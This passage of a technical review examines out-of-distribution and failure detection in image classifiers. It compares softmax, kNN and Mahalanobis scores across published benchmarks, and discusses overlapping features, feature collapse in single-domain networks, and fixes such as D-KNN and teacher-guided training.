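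A builder therefore shouldn't choose between the two distances from an overall ranking. Both are easy to test on a given network, as long as the tests use normalised features and the same OOD images for both.

### Altered images of known classes

Zhang and colleagues count altered images of known classes as ID. In their full-spectrum tests for ImageNet, the ID test set also includes photographs with artificial damage such as blur or noise, artistic renderings, and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test images. The OOD sets stay the same.

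Most detectors lost more than 0.1 in near-OOD AUROC under this test. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability on a ResNet-50 fell from 0.760 to 0.608. A threshold set to reject 5% of clean images would reject a far larger share of the altered ones.

PyTorch-OOD, another software library for testing detectors, treats altered images of known classes as OOD. Flagging every sketch of a dog would raise a detector's score under PyTorch-OOD and lower it under the full-spectrum test, so results from the two can't be compared.

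Neither convention suits every application. Flagging altered images rejects some that the classifier would have recognised, but accepting them all is risky. In the full-spectrum test, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4%, so the classifier mislabels many of the images that a detector is supposed to accept.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting wrong answers

Failure detection, the task of detecting a classifier's wrong answers, is separate from OOD detection because a classifier can label an unusual image correctly and an ordinary one incorrectly. AUROC can also measure failure detection, as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a more favourable score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

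In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) tested 16 detectors on skin photographs and breast ultrasound images. They trained networks to diagnose skin lesions from photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations. The OOD images were 250 skin photographs with a ruler and 228 ultrasound images with annotations. These had the same diagnoses as the training images and differed only in appearance. The table gives AUROC for two of the detectors.

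| Images and network | Softmax, OOD inputs | Softmax, wrong answers | Mahalanobis, OOD inputs | Mahalanobis, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.769 | 0.621 |
| Skin, VGG-16 | 0.519 | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.578 |
| Breast, ResNet-18 | 0.558 | 0.663 | 0.771 | 0.527 |
| Breast, VGG-16 | 0.524 | 0.624 | 0.725 | 0.522 |

The softmax probability was little better than guessing at finding rulers and annotations, but it was better than the Mahalanobis distance at finding wrong diagnoses. The distance came from an early layer, which responds to simple visual details, but Anthony and Kamnitsas report that it was weak on diagnoses at every layer they tried.

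They also removed each ruler or annotation by covering it with other parts of the same image, then compared the classifier's predictions before and after. In some cases the ruler or annotation had made the classifier more confident, and some diagnoses were correct only when it was present. A failure-detection score counts these correct diagnoses as successes, even though the classifier relied on the ruler or annotation and could fail if rulers became common in photographs of a different condition.

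Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both scores, first rejecting images with a large distance and then those with a low softmax probability. In their tests, the remaining predictions were more accurate and less affected by the artefacts, but the system rejected more images. If each step accepts 95% of ID inputs and the two reject independently, the system accepts only about 90% of them. To keep overall acceptance at 95%, each step would have to accept about 97.5%.

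Distance is also weak at finding wrong answers on non-medical images. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested failure detection on altered ImageNet images. Their method, CANARY, adds a distance to the softmax probability. The table gives AUROC averaged over 77 test sets.

| Network | Softmax | kNN | Mahalanobis | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.4939 | 0.4231 | 0.8545 |
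| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.5251 | 0.8070 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.6837 | 0.7756 | 0.8406 |

On ViT-B/16, kNN separated correct from wrong predictions no better than chance. One reason is that the ordinary kNN distance ignores which class the classifier predicted. If the classifier labels a husky-like wolf as a husky, the image may still lie close to the stored features of wolves and pass as familiar, although the label is wrong.

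CANARY compares an image only with correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It first removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most, because Shin and Kim found that the class information in those directions largely repeats what the softmax probability contains. It then measures the distance to the 100th nearest neighbour in the remaining directions.

To combine this distance with the softmax probability, CANARY converts each into a value between 0 and 1 that shows how typical it is of correctly classified validation images. If s_m is the value for the softmax probability, s_r the value for the distance, and w a weight chosen on ID images, the score is:

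S = w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r

Suppose w = 0.9 and s_m = 0.8. If s_r is also 0.8, the score is −0.22. If the distance is unusually large and s_r is only 0.1, the score falls to −0.43, the same as if both values were 0.65. The distance can therefore lower the ranking of a confident answer without overriding the softmax probability.

CANARY's gains over softmax are small but consistent, at most 0.009 in the table. It matched or beat softmax by AUROC in 379 of 385 combinations of network and test set, covering five networks, and its largest loss was 0.0002. It helps most where the softmax probability is weakest.

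Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier reached a similar conclusion on smaller datasets. For both convolutional networks and transformers, simple scores based on the classifier's probabilities were best at detecting misclassified images from known classes, while the best score for OOD inputs depended on the network and the kind of shift. A builder who wants to catch wrong answers should therefore start with the softmax probability and add a distance score only if it helps on held-out images. Some errors will still go undetected, and Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect a confident mistake when the image's features are fully typical of the wrong class.

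## Unfamiliar inputs whose features fall among the training features

CANARY has difficulty with mistakes that look typical, and OOD detection has a similar problem. If an unfamiliar input has features typical of the training data, no distance formula, value of k or threshold will reveal it. The optimality theorem for the kNN detector excludes this case by assuming that unfamiliar inputs never fall in the dense ID region.

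Li and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs often have features that fall among the training features, because training gives a classifier no reason to keep features that separate its own classes from anything else. An image that looks nothing like the training data to a person can therefore still produce features similar to those of the training data. In *Position*, the version of their work published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is "no simple fix".

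### Dogs among the cats

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified 95% of its test images correctly. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. On a plot of the two main directions in the features, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats.

The likely reason is that fur, ears and four legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have them too. The network would need finer details only if it also had to tell cats from other animals.

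The distance failed in this experiment, but the features of cats and dogs may still be distinguishable. With three classes, the two main directions mostly reflect how those classes differ from one another, and dogs might still differ from cats in the other 510 directions of a ResNet-18's features. A three-class network is also an extreme case. A network trained on ImageNet, which includes more than 100 dog breeds, has to learn much finer details of animals.

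### Separating two sources of error

Li and colleagues measured the problem on larger networks by splitting the error of the Mahalanobis distance into parts. They used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and took the unfamiliar images from ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist.

One source of error is that in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can have indistinguishable features. To measure this error, researchers trained a linear classifier on examples of both groups and tested it on held-out examples. Because this classifier learns from OOD examples, which a real detector does not have, they treat its AUROC as the best that any feature-based detector could achieve. They call the difference between that AUROC and 1 irreducible error.

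The other source is irrelevant directions, which add noise to the distance and hide the useful ones. Li and colleagues found the principal directions of the ID and OOD features together, then computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them. Choosing whichever number gave the highest AUROC raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

Suppose the ordinary Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.80, the distance in the best directions 0.91 and the linear classifier 0.95. The total error is 0.20. Indistinguishable features account for 0.05 of it, irrelevant directions for 0.11, and other shortcomings of the distance for the remaining 0.04.

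For the two transformers, irrelevant directions explained almost all the error that Li and colleagues considered reducible. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are both designed to limit the influence of uninformative directions, but on ImageNet-OOD they improved the transformers' detection little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. Hybrid scores also fail when unfamiliar and familiar inputs have indistinguishable features.

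### Why ID data can't reveal the useful directions

An example from the paper has one feature, with ID inputs drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector built only from ID data has to measure distance from 0 in both directions, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. If the OOD inputs are known to lie to the right, the detector can rank inputs by their value instead, which gives 0.921. The same ranking would give 0.079 if the OOD inputs lay to the left.

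Uninformative features make the loss much larger, as in the earlier simulation with 1,024 features. Adding 511 features that have the same distribution in both groups, for a total of 512 as in a ResNet-18, lowers the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance to about 0.54. A linear classifier trained on enough examples of both groups could still reach 0.92 by ignoring the added features. The AUROC of 0.537 for dogs could therefore come from irrelevant directions instead of overlapping features.

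Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, proves a more general version. If OOD features have the same spread as ID features but a different mean, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis distance from a single mean depends on how many standard deviations the mean has moved. The direction of the move doesn't affect the score, so the detector can't give extra weight to the direction that matters.

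That direction also differs between OOD datasets. The 32 directions that best revealed ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

A more accurate model of the ID features can make detection worse. Li and colleagues took the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and gradually replaced their measured covariance with one that treats every direction alike. The model fitted the ID data increasingly poorly, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. Balachandran's explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance magnifies low-variance directions, where ID and OOD inputs may differ little. In Balachandran's measurements, 86% to 94% of the difference between ID and OOD inputs lay in the 10% of directions with the most variance. But Janiak and colleagues found a transformer whose detection relied mainly on low-variance directions, so ignoring the variances won't help every model.

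Giving the network some OOD examples helps only with inputs similar to those examples. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unfamiliar". The network put bottles and cans in the third class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

### What larger networks still miss

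Li and colleagues repeated the measurements on 12 networks of increasing size and broader pre-training. On ImageNet-OOD, the error from indistinguishable features fell slowly and was still more than 5 percentage points for the largest network, a ViT-G/14 trained with DINOv2 on a huge image collection. The best of six detectors performed worse than the linear classifier at every size, and using OOD data to choose directions closed much of that gap.

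The DINOv2 result doesn't fully fit the original argument. DINOv2 learns its features without class labels, so training for a particular classification task can't explain why it misses differences between known and new classes. Its remaining error must have some other cause, such as ambiguous images or the limits of the linear classifier.

More recent results on ImageNet-OOD suggest that the content of pre-training matters more than size. The table gives the highest AUROC among the 21 detectors in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*.

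| Network | Parameters | Trained on ImageNet-21k labels | Best AUROC on ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | No | 0.856 |
| DINOv3-7B | 6.7 billion | No | 0.900 |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | No | 0.915 |
| SwinV2-B | 88 million | Yes | 0.913 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | Yes | 0.932 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | Yes | 0.933 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 198 million | Yes | 0.945 |
| EVA02-L | 305 million | Yes | 0.962 |

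EVA02-L's total error is 3.8 points, less than the error Li and colleagues attribute to indistinguishable features alone in the much larger DINOv2 network. "Irreducible" error is therefore specific to a network's features rather than inherent in the detection task.

However, the images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21k, so the networks in the last five rows had learned to recognise many of the supposedly unseen classes before they were fine-tuned on the standard 1,000. Li and colleagues noticed the same jump in their own tests of 54 networks. The jump supports their basic claim, since these networks had been trained to make the distinctions that the detector needed. But the scores overestimate how well they would detect objects missing from both training sets.

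### The linear classifier as a ceiling

A distance-based detector can outperform a linear classifier that uses the same features. Suppose a network computes one feature, with one known class at −1, another at 1 and an unfamiliar class at 0. A linear classifier can only rank inputs by increasing or decreasing feature value. Either way, it correctly orders half of the pairs of known and unfamiliar inputs, for an AUROC of 0.5. The distance to the nearest stored example is 0 for the known classes and 1 for the unfamiliar one, so a kNN detector has an AUROC of 1.

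This weakness matters because distance-based detectors are designed to find unfamiliar inputs that fall between known classes. It is probably smaller in practice, because a linear classifier has many more ways to separate two groups when there are hundreds of features. A classifier trained on too few examples would also separate the groups less well than the best linear classifier could, which would again make the irreducible error look larger than it is.

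The features can also look better than they are, because a linear classifier can use any difference between two datasets, such as framing, image quality or compression, and may separate them without detecting new classes. This is less of a concern for ImageNet-OOD than for Textures, because ImageNet-OOD comes from the same larger collection as ImageNet.

### Mislabelled test images

Mislabelled images also raise the measured error. If an OOD test image actually shows a known class, about half of the comparisons involving it would count as wrong even for a perfect detector. If 10% of the OOD images were mislabelled, a perfect detector would lose about 5 points of AUROC.

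The effect is large on Textures, one of the three datasets in the error analysis, because about a quarter of its images show known objects. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports that Mahalanobis++ with EVA02-L had an AUROC of 0.941 on the full dataset and 0.983 on a cleaned sample of 288 images, so more than two-thirds of the apparent error disappeared.

ImageNet-OOD is a fairer test because its makers checked every image for known objects, but some errors remain among the ID images. The 50,000 validation images that usually serve as the ID test set include the 655 OOD images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* and another 980 that are too ambiguous to label. The 655 images would lower a perfect detector's AUROC by about 0.7 points. If all 980 ambiguous images were also OOD, the total drop would be about 1.6 points. Labelling errors in the ID images could therefore explain part of DINOv2's remaining error of more than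 5 points, but probably not all of it.

### Replies and counter-evidence

No one appears to have published a direct rebuttal of Li and colleagues. Balachandran comes closest to a reply, but describes the two sets of findings as complementary. In 19 test settings covering images, text and documents, a linear classifier given OOD examples had AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, and the best detector without them usually did worse.

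That gap varied greatly. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD inputs, the plain Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier both scored 0.999. For most near-OOD inputs, the gap was between 0.02 and 0.10. In the hardest setting, online posts about Mac hardware, the linear classifier scored 0.882 and the best detector scored 0.595. These gaps are only approximate, because the linear classifier used 77 measurements of how an input's features change when parts of the network are switched off, while the ordinary distances used the features themselves.

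A distance can work well on near-OOD inputs when the features are good enough. Barkley and colleagues found that a Mahalanobis distance without class labels detected near-OOD inputs much better as the DINOv3 encoder grew. With the largest encoder, AUROC reached 0.865 on SSB-hard and 0.908 on NINCO. Still, an AUROC of 0.865 means that, given one familiar and one unfamiliar input, the detector ranks them in the wrong order more than one time in eight.

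A better distance measure can also find differences that an existing one misses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) measures how far an input's features would have to move for the classifier to choose each of the other classes. The score is the average of these distances divided by the input's distance from the mean of all training features. A lower score indicates a less familiar input, because unfamiliar inputs tend to lie closer to the boundaries between classes.

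On CIFAR-100 networks, this score averaged an AUROC of 0.971 over four far-OOD datasets, compared with 0.829 for kNN on the same networks. Both scores used penultimate features and neither used OOD examples, so most of kNN's errors can't have come from indistinguishable features. But the improvement is surprisingly large and needs replication. An existing detector that approximates the same distances scored only 0.820, and on CIFAR-10 the new score performed about as well as kNN. In these comparisons, Stoica and colleagues also didn't test near-OOD inputs, for which overlap is most likely.

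*Fi-ImageNet-1k* provides a way to test whether detection fails because of the features or because the detector lacks information about what to look for. It uses eight vision-language models, which place images and words in the same feature space. The detector compares an image with the names of the 1,000 known classes and with a list of other names. It flags the image if too much of the image's total similarity is to the other names. The table shows the average FPR95 on the 655 mislabelled ImageNet images.

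| Source of the other names | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None, known classes only | 77.8% |
| A general English dictionary | 74.6% |
| Close relatives of each known class, listed by a language model | 58.6% |
| The true names of the unfamiliar objects | 13.8% |

Given the true names of the unfamiliar objects, the same image features separate most of them from the known classes. A real detector wouldn't have those names, but the result shows that the features can be distinguished. It supports the other half of Li and colleagues' argument, that a detector needs some information about what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

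### Inspecting the nearest stored examples

A builder can look for overlap by displaying each OOD test image that the detector accepted beside its nearest stored images and their labels. A Mahalanobis detector doesn't need a feature bank, but a random sample of training features is enough for this check.

An accepted image's nearest neighbours can indicate why the detector accepted it. If they show the same object as the image, one of the labels is probably wrong, as with the zebras in Textures. If nearly all of them come from one similar class, such as cats when the image shows a dog, the features of the two classes may overlap. If they come from many unrelated classes, the cause is more likely to be general, such as the short feature vectors of nearly blank images.

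Some images will remain unclear. The annotators for *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reviewed 2,597 validation images to which an earlier project had assigned no ImageNet class. For each image, they had the most similar known classes, the results of a reverse image search and a description from a language model, but they still could not reach a decision on 980 of the images. Forcing a decision on such images would add errors to the test set.

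In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) quantify the idea by computing the share of each example's k nearest neighbours that have a different label, then averaging over the dataset. A value of 0 means every neighbourhood contains only one class. Complete mixing of ten equally large classes would give about 0.9.

They then held out each class in turn as the unfamiliar one and tested three simple detectors. On Fashion-MNIST, using raw pixels, the average share was 0.24, and AUROC fell below 0.5 in 3% of the tests. On CIFAR-10, the share was 0.76, and AUROC fell below 0.5 in 43% of the tests. The ranking can reverse in this way when the held-out class lies in the dense middle of the features and many known examples lie near the edges. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because AUROC was above 0.5 for other held-out classes.

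Ascárate and colleagues used pixels and the features of an image-compression network, which mix classes more than a classifier's features do. A classifier usually separates known classes well, so an average over all classes could hide a new class's overlap with a known one. A more informative test would take equal numbers of images from the new class and the most similar known class, and compute the share for the new class alone, which would be about 0.5 if the two classes mixed completely.

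### Holding out whole classes

Inspection needs unfamiliar images, which a builder may not have. One solution is to treat a known class as unfamiliar:

1. Choose a class that resembles the new inputs expected in use.
2. Remove all its images from the training data and train the network again.
3. Build the feature bank, or the class means and covariance, without that class.
4. Set the threshold on held-out images of the remaining classes.
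5. Test the detector on the removed class, then repeat with other classes.

Results can be meaningless if the class meant to be unfamiliar is left in the training data. Balachandran found an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector that was supposed to flag office memos among other scanned documents. The network had trained on memos, and the detector's stored data included them, so treating them as familiar was correct. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The AUROC for the plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

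Removing the class only from the bank isn't enough, because the network has still learned to separate that class from the others, which it wouldn't have done for a new class. Balachandran removed classes from the stored data without retraining in 20 tests on CIFAR networks, and the better of the kNN and Mahalanobis distances had an AUROC between 0.81 and 1.00. Such results can help identify a faulty test, but they overestimate how well the detector will handle new classes.

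Results for one class may not apply to another. After retraining, the Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.862 and 0.937 on four types of document but 0.514 on the posts about Mac hardware, so a builder should report the worst class as well as the average. Holding out classes is especially informative for a classifier trained on a single visual domain, where *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes the detection of new classes as "largely unsolved".

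A linear classifier can then help find the cause of a poor result. The builder trains it on some images from the removed class and the remaining classes, and tests it on other images from both groups. If the classifier separates the two groups well but the distance doesn't, irrelevant directions are the likely cause, and normalisation or a different score may help. If neither separates them, the features probably overlap, and the builder needs a different network or a separate encoder.

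A near-perfect linear classifier combined with a very poor distance score is a reason to recheck the test itself. Balachandran treated an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the linear classifier and below 0.65 for the distance as a warning that the "unfamiliar" class was still in the stored data. This rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate errors and gave one false alarm in 32 correct tests. The false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, datasets so similar that the distance did badly even though the setup was correct.

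## Classifiers trained on a single visual domain

A classifier trained on one kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures, can miss images that look nothing like its training data. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to tell types of colon tissue apart, then showed it images from other domains. A kNN detector on this network had to flag 26.7% of the familiar tissue images to catch 95% of handwritten digits. A detector using the maximum softmax probability had to flag 96.1% of the tissue images to catch 95% of texture close-ups, which is no better than guessing. On a network for satellite images, the softmax probability was better at detecting unseen types of land (41.3% false alarms) than images from other domains (49.8%).

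These percentages use the version of FPR95 that counts false alarms. *Beyond the Class Subspace*, a March 2026 paper from the same group, also uses this version. It calls the failure domain-sensitivity collapse and proposes a geometric explanation and a fix.

### Why training discards what all classes share

Colon slides share the same kind of stain, magnification and texture. A feature that registers these has nearly the same value for every class, so it can't help distinguish the classes, and keeping it doesn't lower the cross-entropy loss. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, therefore tends to remove it.

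The 2026 paper derives this for a linear model whose inputs combine a class signal with a part unrelated to class. Weights on the unrelated part raise the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best solution sets them to zero. Changes to that part of the input, however large, then have no effect on the features. Feature variance becomes concentrated in the few directions that separate the classes, with neural collapse as the extreme case. The problem is less severe in ImageNet classifiers because ImageNet's classes also differ in setting and style, which helps to predict the class.

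Yang and colleagues prove a stronger version. If training keeps only the input information needed to predict the class, the features contain no information about the domain. Real training keeps more than that. By their reasoning, detecting other domains well implies that the features still carry domain information, and their kNN detector averaged 25.8% over ten single-domain datasets, far better than guessing. The loss is therefore partial, and its size varies between datasets.

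### Two diagnostics

*Beyond the Class Subspace* measures the collapse in two ways, both based on the variance of the training features. The first is the effective rank. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along principal direction i, then:

r_eff = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

A direction with no variance adds nothing to the sum. For three directions with variance shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the sum is 0.693 and the effective rank is e^0.693 = 2. For shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the sum is 0.112 and the effective rank is 1.12, because nearly all the variance lies along one direction.

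The paper divides the effective rank by the number of known classes, C. The means of C classes span at most C − 1 directions, so the ratio is below 1 if features vary only between classes. With six classes and equally spread means, the ratio is then 5/6, or about 0.83.

The other diagnostic is the share of the total variance that lies within classes. Suppose two equally common classes have means of −1 and 1 on a single feature, with a variance of 0.05 within each class. The variance between classes is 1, so the within-class share is 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. Complete neural collapse would give 0%.

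### Eight benchmarks, two without collapse

The researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on each of eight datasets. They held out about a third of the classes as unseen and repeated this with five selections of classes. The images from other domains were digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, general photographs and chest X-rays. The table gives both diagnostics and the FPR95 on these other domains.

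| Training images | Known classes | Effective rank / C | Within-class share | kNN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 0.86 | 0.9% | 13.26% | 12.67% |
| Clothing | 7 | 0.88 | 2.8% | 14.88% | 6.34% |
| Food | 67 | 0.97 | 2.0% | 62.75% | 52.22% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 1.06 | 7.2% | 31.54% | 3.65% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 1.13 | 65.1% | 33.91% | 30.17% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 1.15 | 6.5% | 31.37% | 13.69% |
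| Waste | 6 | 13.17 | 77.2% | 31.77% | 14.49% |
| Rocks | 5 | 61.58 | 89.5% | 60.39% | 46.54% |

The paper classifies the first six as cases of severe collapse. Photographs of waste and rocks vary so much within each class that the network kept many more directions. Yoga is a doubtful case because its ratio is close to 1 but most of its variance lies within classes.

The colon network is the most collapsed on both measures but has the lowest kNN FPR95, while the rock network is the least collapsed and has nearly the highest. This is the opposite of what one would expect if collapse were the main cause of poor detection. The two worst detection results come from the two least accurate classifiers, food (52.9% accuracy) and rocks (66.5%), so weak classification may matter as much as collapse. The rock dataset also had only 1,245 training images. The waste and rock results support the paper's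 account of where collapse occurs, but they don't show that a network without collapse detects other domains well.

### The bound on kNN scores

The paper's main theorem limits how far the kNN distances of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can differ. It splits each feature vector z into a part inside the class subspace, which contains the few high-variance directions, and a remainder z⊥ along the suppressed directions. The squared length of z⊥ is called its energy. The theorem relies on three conditions:

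- The difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs lies mainly in directions where familiar features vary little.
- Inside the class subspace, the two groups differ by only a small amount ε.
- The average energy in the suppressed directions, E[‖z⊥‖²], is at most a small number τ². The proof needs this for both groups.

Under these conditions:

W₁(kNN distances of ID inputs, kNN distances of OOD inputs) ≤ L·ε + 4L·τ²

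Here L is at most 1. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that would turn one group's scores into the other's. With L = 1, ε = 0.02 and τ² = 0.01, the two groups of scores could differ by at most 0.06 on average.

The τ² term is correct for squared distances, but the kNN detector uses unsquared distances. Suppose every familiar input coincides with at least k stored vectors and has no energy in the suppressed directions. Suppose also that every unfamiliar input matches some of those vectors inside the class subspace but lies 0.1 away from them in a suppressed direction. Then ε = 0 and τ² = 0.01, so the bound is 0.04, but the kNN distances are 0 for familiar inputs and 0.1 for unfamiliar ones. The first step of the paper's proof gives a term proportional to τ, which would allow this difference because τ is larger than τ² when τ is small.

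A small difference between familiar and unfamiliar scores also doesn't imply poor detection, and the AUROC in the same example is 1. Detection depends on the size of the difference relative to the spread of familiar scores, which collapse also reduces. The paper fairly describes its bounds as diagnostic rather than tight. They explain how the difference can become small, but detection fails only if something else obscures it.

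### Why Mahalanobis distance might fail too

Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so it should magnify a signal in the suppressed directions. The paper argues that regularisation prevents this. To invert the covariance matrix reliably, practitioners often add a small constant δ to every variance. The squared distance is then the sum of aᵢ²/(vᵢ + δ), where aᵢ is the offset and vᵢ the variance in direction i. The suppressed directions can therefore add no more than their total squared offset divided by δ, however small their variances are.

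With a squared offset of 0.01, that limit is 1 if δ = 0.01 and 100 if δ = 0.0001. The argument therefore works only when δ is large compared with the energy of unfamiliar inputs. In the experiments, Mahalanobis distance did better than kNN on all eight benchmarks. On kidney tissue, its FPR95 was 3.65%, compared with 31.54% for kNN, so that network's features retained a strong signal about other domains.

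The paper's measurements support this reading. On average, OOD inputs had more energy in the suppressed directions than ID inputs in 28 of 30 tests on the six severely collapsed datasets, and in all 10 tests on waste and rocks. The researchers predicted this, because their explanation places the signal in those directions. But their proof also requires the energy of OOD inputs to be small. Both can be true if that energy is higher than for ID inputs but still small compared with distances inside the class subspace. An ordinary distance would then miss a signal that a rescaled distance could detect.

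*CORE* found a related signal in the remainder's direction rather than its length. For familiar inputs, the remainder tends to point the same way as the average remainder of the predicted class. The average cosine between the two was higher for ID than for OOD inputs in all five settings, by 0.048 to 0.086 for convolutional networks and by 0.267 and 0.325 for two transformers. So suppression is far from complete, at least in those networks.

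### Rescaling the suppressed directions

If the signal is present but small, a detector can recover it without retraining the network. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* with D-KNN, which computes one kNN distance for the main directions and another for the remainder. It standardizes each distance using the mean and standard deviation of that distance for familiar inputs, then takes a weighted sum of the two.

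Suppose familiar inputs have an average distance of 0.50 in the main directions, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and an average distance of 0.02 in the remaining directions, with a standard deviation of 0.005. An unfamiliar input has distances of 0.50 and 0.05. Combining them into one Euclidean distance gives 0.5025, compared with 0.5004 for a typical familiar input, a difference too small to notice. After rescaling, the unfamiliar input is average in the main directions but six standard deviations above average in the remaining ones.

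On a network trained on CIFAR-100, D-KNN lowered the FPR95 for handwritten digits from 31.3% to 2.3%, and the average over seven OOD datasets from 36.8% to 26.7%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, it lowered the FPR95 much less, from 57.1% to 54.6%, and raised it for textures from 11.9% to 15.9%.

These results support the idea that high-variance directions can mask a signal, but they weaken the claim that single-domain training causes the masking, since CIFAR-100 covers many kinds of object and scene. Peng and colleagues prove that detection errors vanish as collapse becomes complete, provided that unfamiliar inputs keep a fixed distance from familiar ones in the remainder. *Beyond the Class Subspace* instead assumes that training also suppresses that distance. The experiments with D-KNN don't show which assumption holds for single-domain classifiers, because they cover only CIFAR and ImageNet networks.

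### Mixed evidence from medical images

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) independently tested single-domain classifiers. They trained three medical classifiers: one for cells in tissue slides, one for surgical instruments in video frames, and one for signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The far-OOD images were also medical, but came from other procedures or parts of the body. The table gives AUROC on these far-OOD images.

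| Training images | Softmax | kNN | Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | Mahalanobis, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 0.809 | 0.902 | 0.909 | 1.000 |
| Surgical video | 0.325 | 0.378 | 0.515 | 0.985 |
| Brain scans | 0.785 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The kNN distance failed on surgical video. More than half the time, it ranked images of bowel polyps and eye surgery as more familiar than ordinary test images. It was perfect on brain scans, so training on a single domain doesn't always cause failure. Gutbrod and colleagues didn't measure effective rank, and overlapping features could explain part of the failure on video. In a near-OOD test, for example, many frames of robotic instruments had features close to those of graspers, a known class.

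The last column shows that much of the missing information is still present in earlier layers. The figures are optimistic because the detector learned its layer weights from examples of OOD images. The detector also performed much worse when the tissue slides came from the same scanner and hospital and only the cell type changed. Earlier layers therefore seem to help detect a change of domain more than a new class.

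The best layer for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on the images. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) found that different unfamiliar patterns in medical images were easiest to detect at different depths, and recommends using several detectors at different layers. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026), which used an encoder trained on images and text, early layers worked best for tissue slides and middle layers for brain scans. On ImageNet, by contrast, the last block of a ResNet-50 worked best, so the usual choice of layer may not be right for a single-domain classifier.

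### What frozen DINOv2 features keep and miss

The clearest evidence that training on a single domain impairs out-of-distribution detection comes from DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. *Beyond the Class Subspace* applied Mahalanobis distance to a small DINOv2 network before and after fine-tuning on the single-domain datasets. The table gives average FPR95.

| DINOv2 features | Other domains | Unseen classes in the same domain |
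|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.09% | 81.21% |
| Fine-tuned | 22.30% | 68.30% |

Fine-tuning made false alarms about 20 times as common for other domains, even though the network's original features separated those domains almost perfectly. But it improved the detection of unseen classes, because the network learned which differences matter, for example between tissue types. The earlier advice to fine-tune on the familiar classes therefore needs qualifying, since fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can help with one kind of unfamiliar input and hurt with another.

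The frozen features did worst on colon tissue, where the FPR95 for unseen classes was 100% and the AUROC was 0.286, so the detector usually ranked unseen tissue types as more familiar than known ones. The choice of score made this failure worse, since Yang and colleagues got an FPR95 of 67.4% on the same dataset using kNN on frozen DINOv2 features. But the FPR95 for kNN still averaged 79.7% over their ten datasets, so changing the score doesn't solve the general problem.

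*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) explains why such features can miss new classes. If an encoder's training objective is independent of the labels, what it learns doesn't depend on which classes count as known. The paper therefore tests detectors by holding out randomly chosen classes, and poor average performance indicates what it calls label blindness. A larger encoder might do better, since Barkley and colleagues found large gains from size on near-OOD photographs. But those photographs were closer to encoders' pre-training data than kidney slides are.

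### Teacher-guided training

Teacher-guided training aims to keep both kinds of information in one network. A frozen DINOv2 network, the teacher, provides an extra training target for the classifier:

1. Compute the teacher's features u(x) for each training image, their overall mean μ and the mean for each class.
2. Subtract μ from u(x), then remove the directions that separate the class means. The rest, u_dom(x), describes how images vary within classes.
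3. Attach a small network h to the classifier's features z and train it to predict u_dom(x).
4. Train the classifier and h together, using the loss L = L_CE + λ·[1 − cos(h(z), u_dom(x))], where L_CE is cross-entropy and λ is usually 1.
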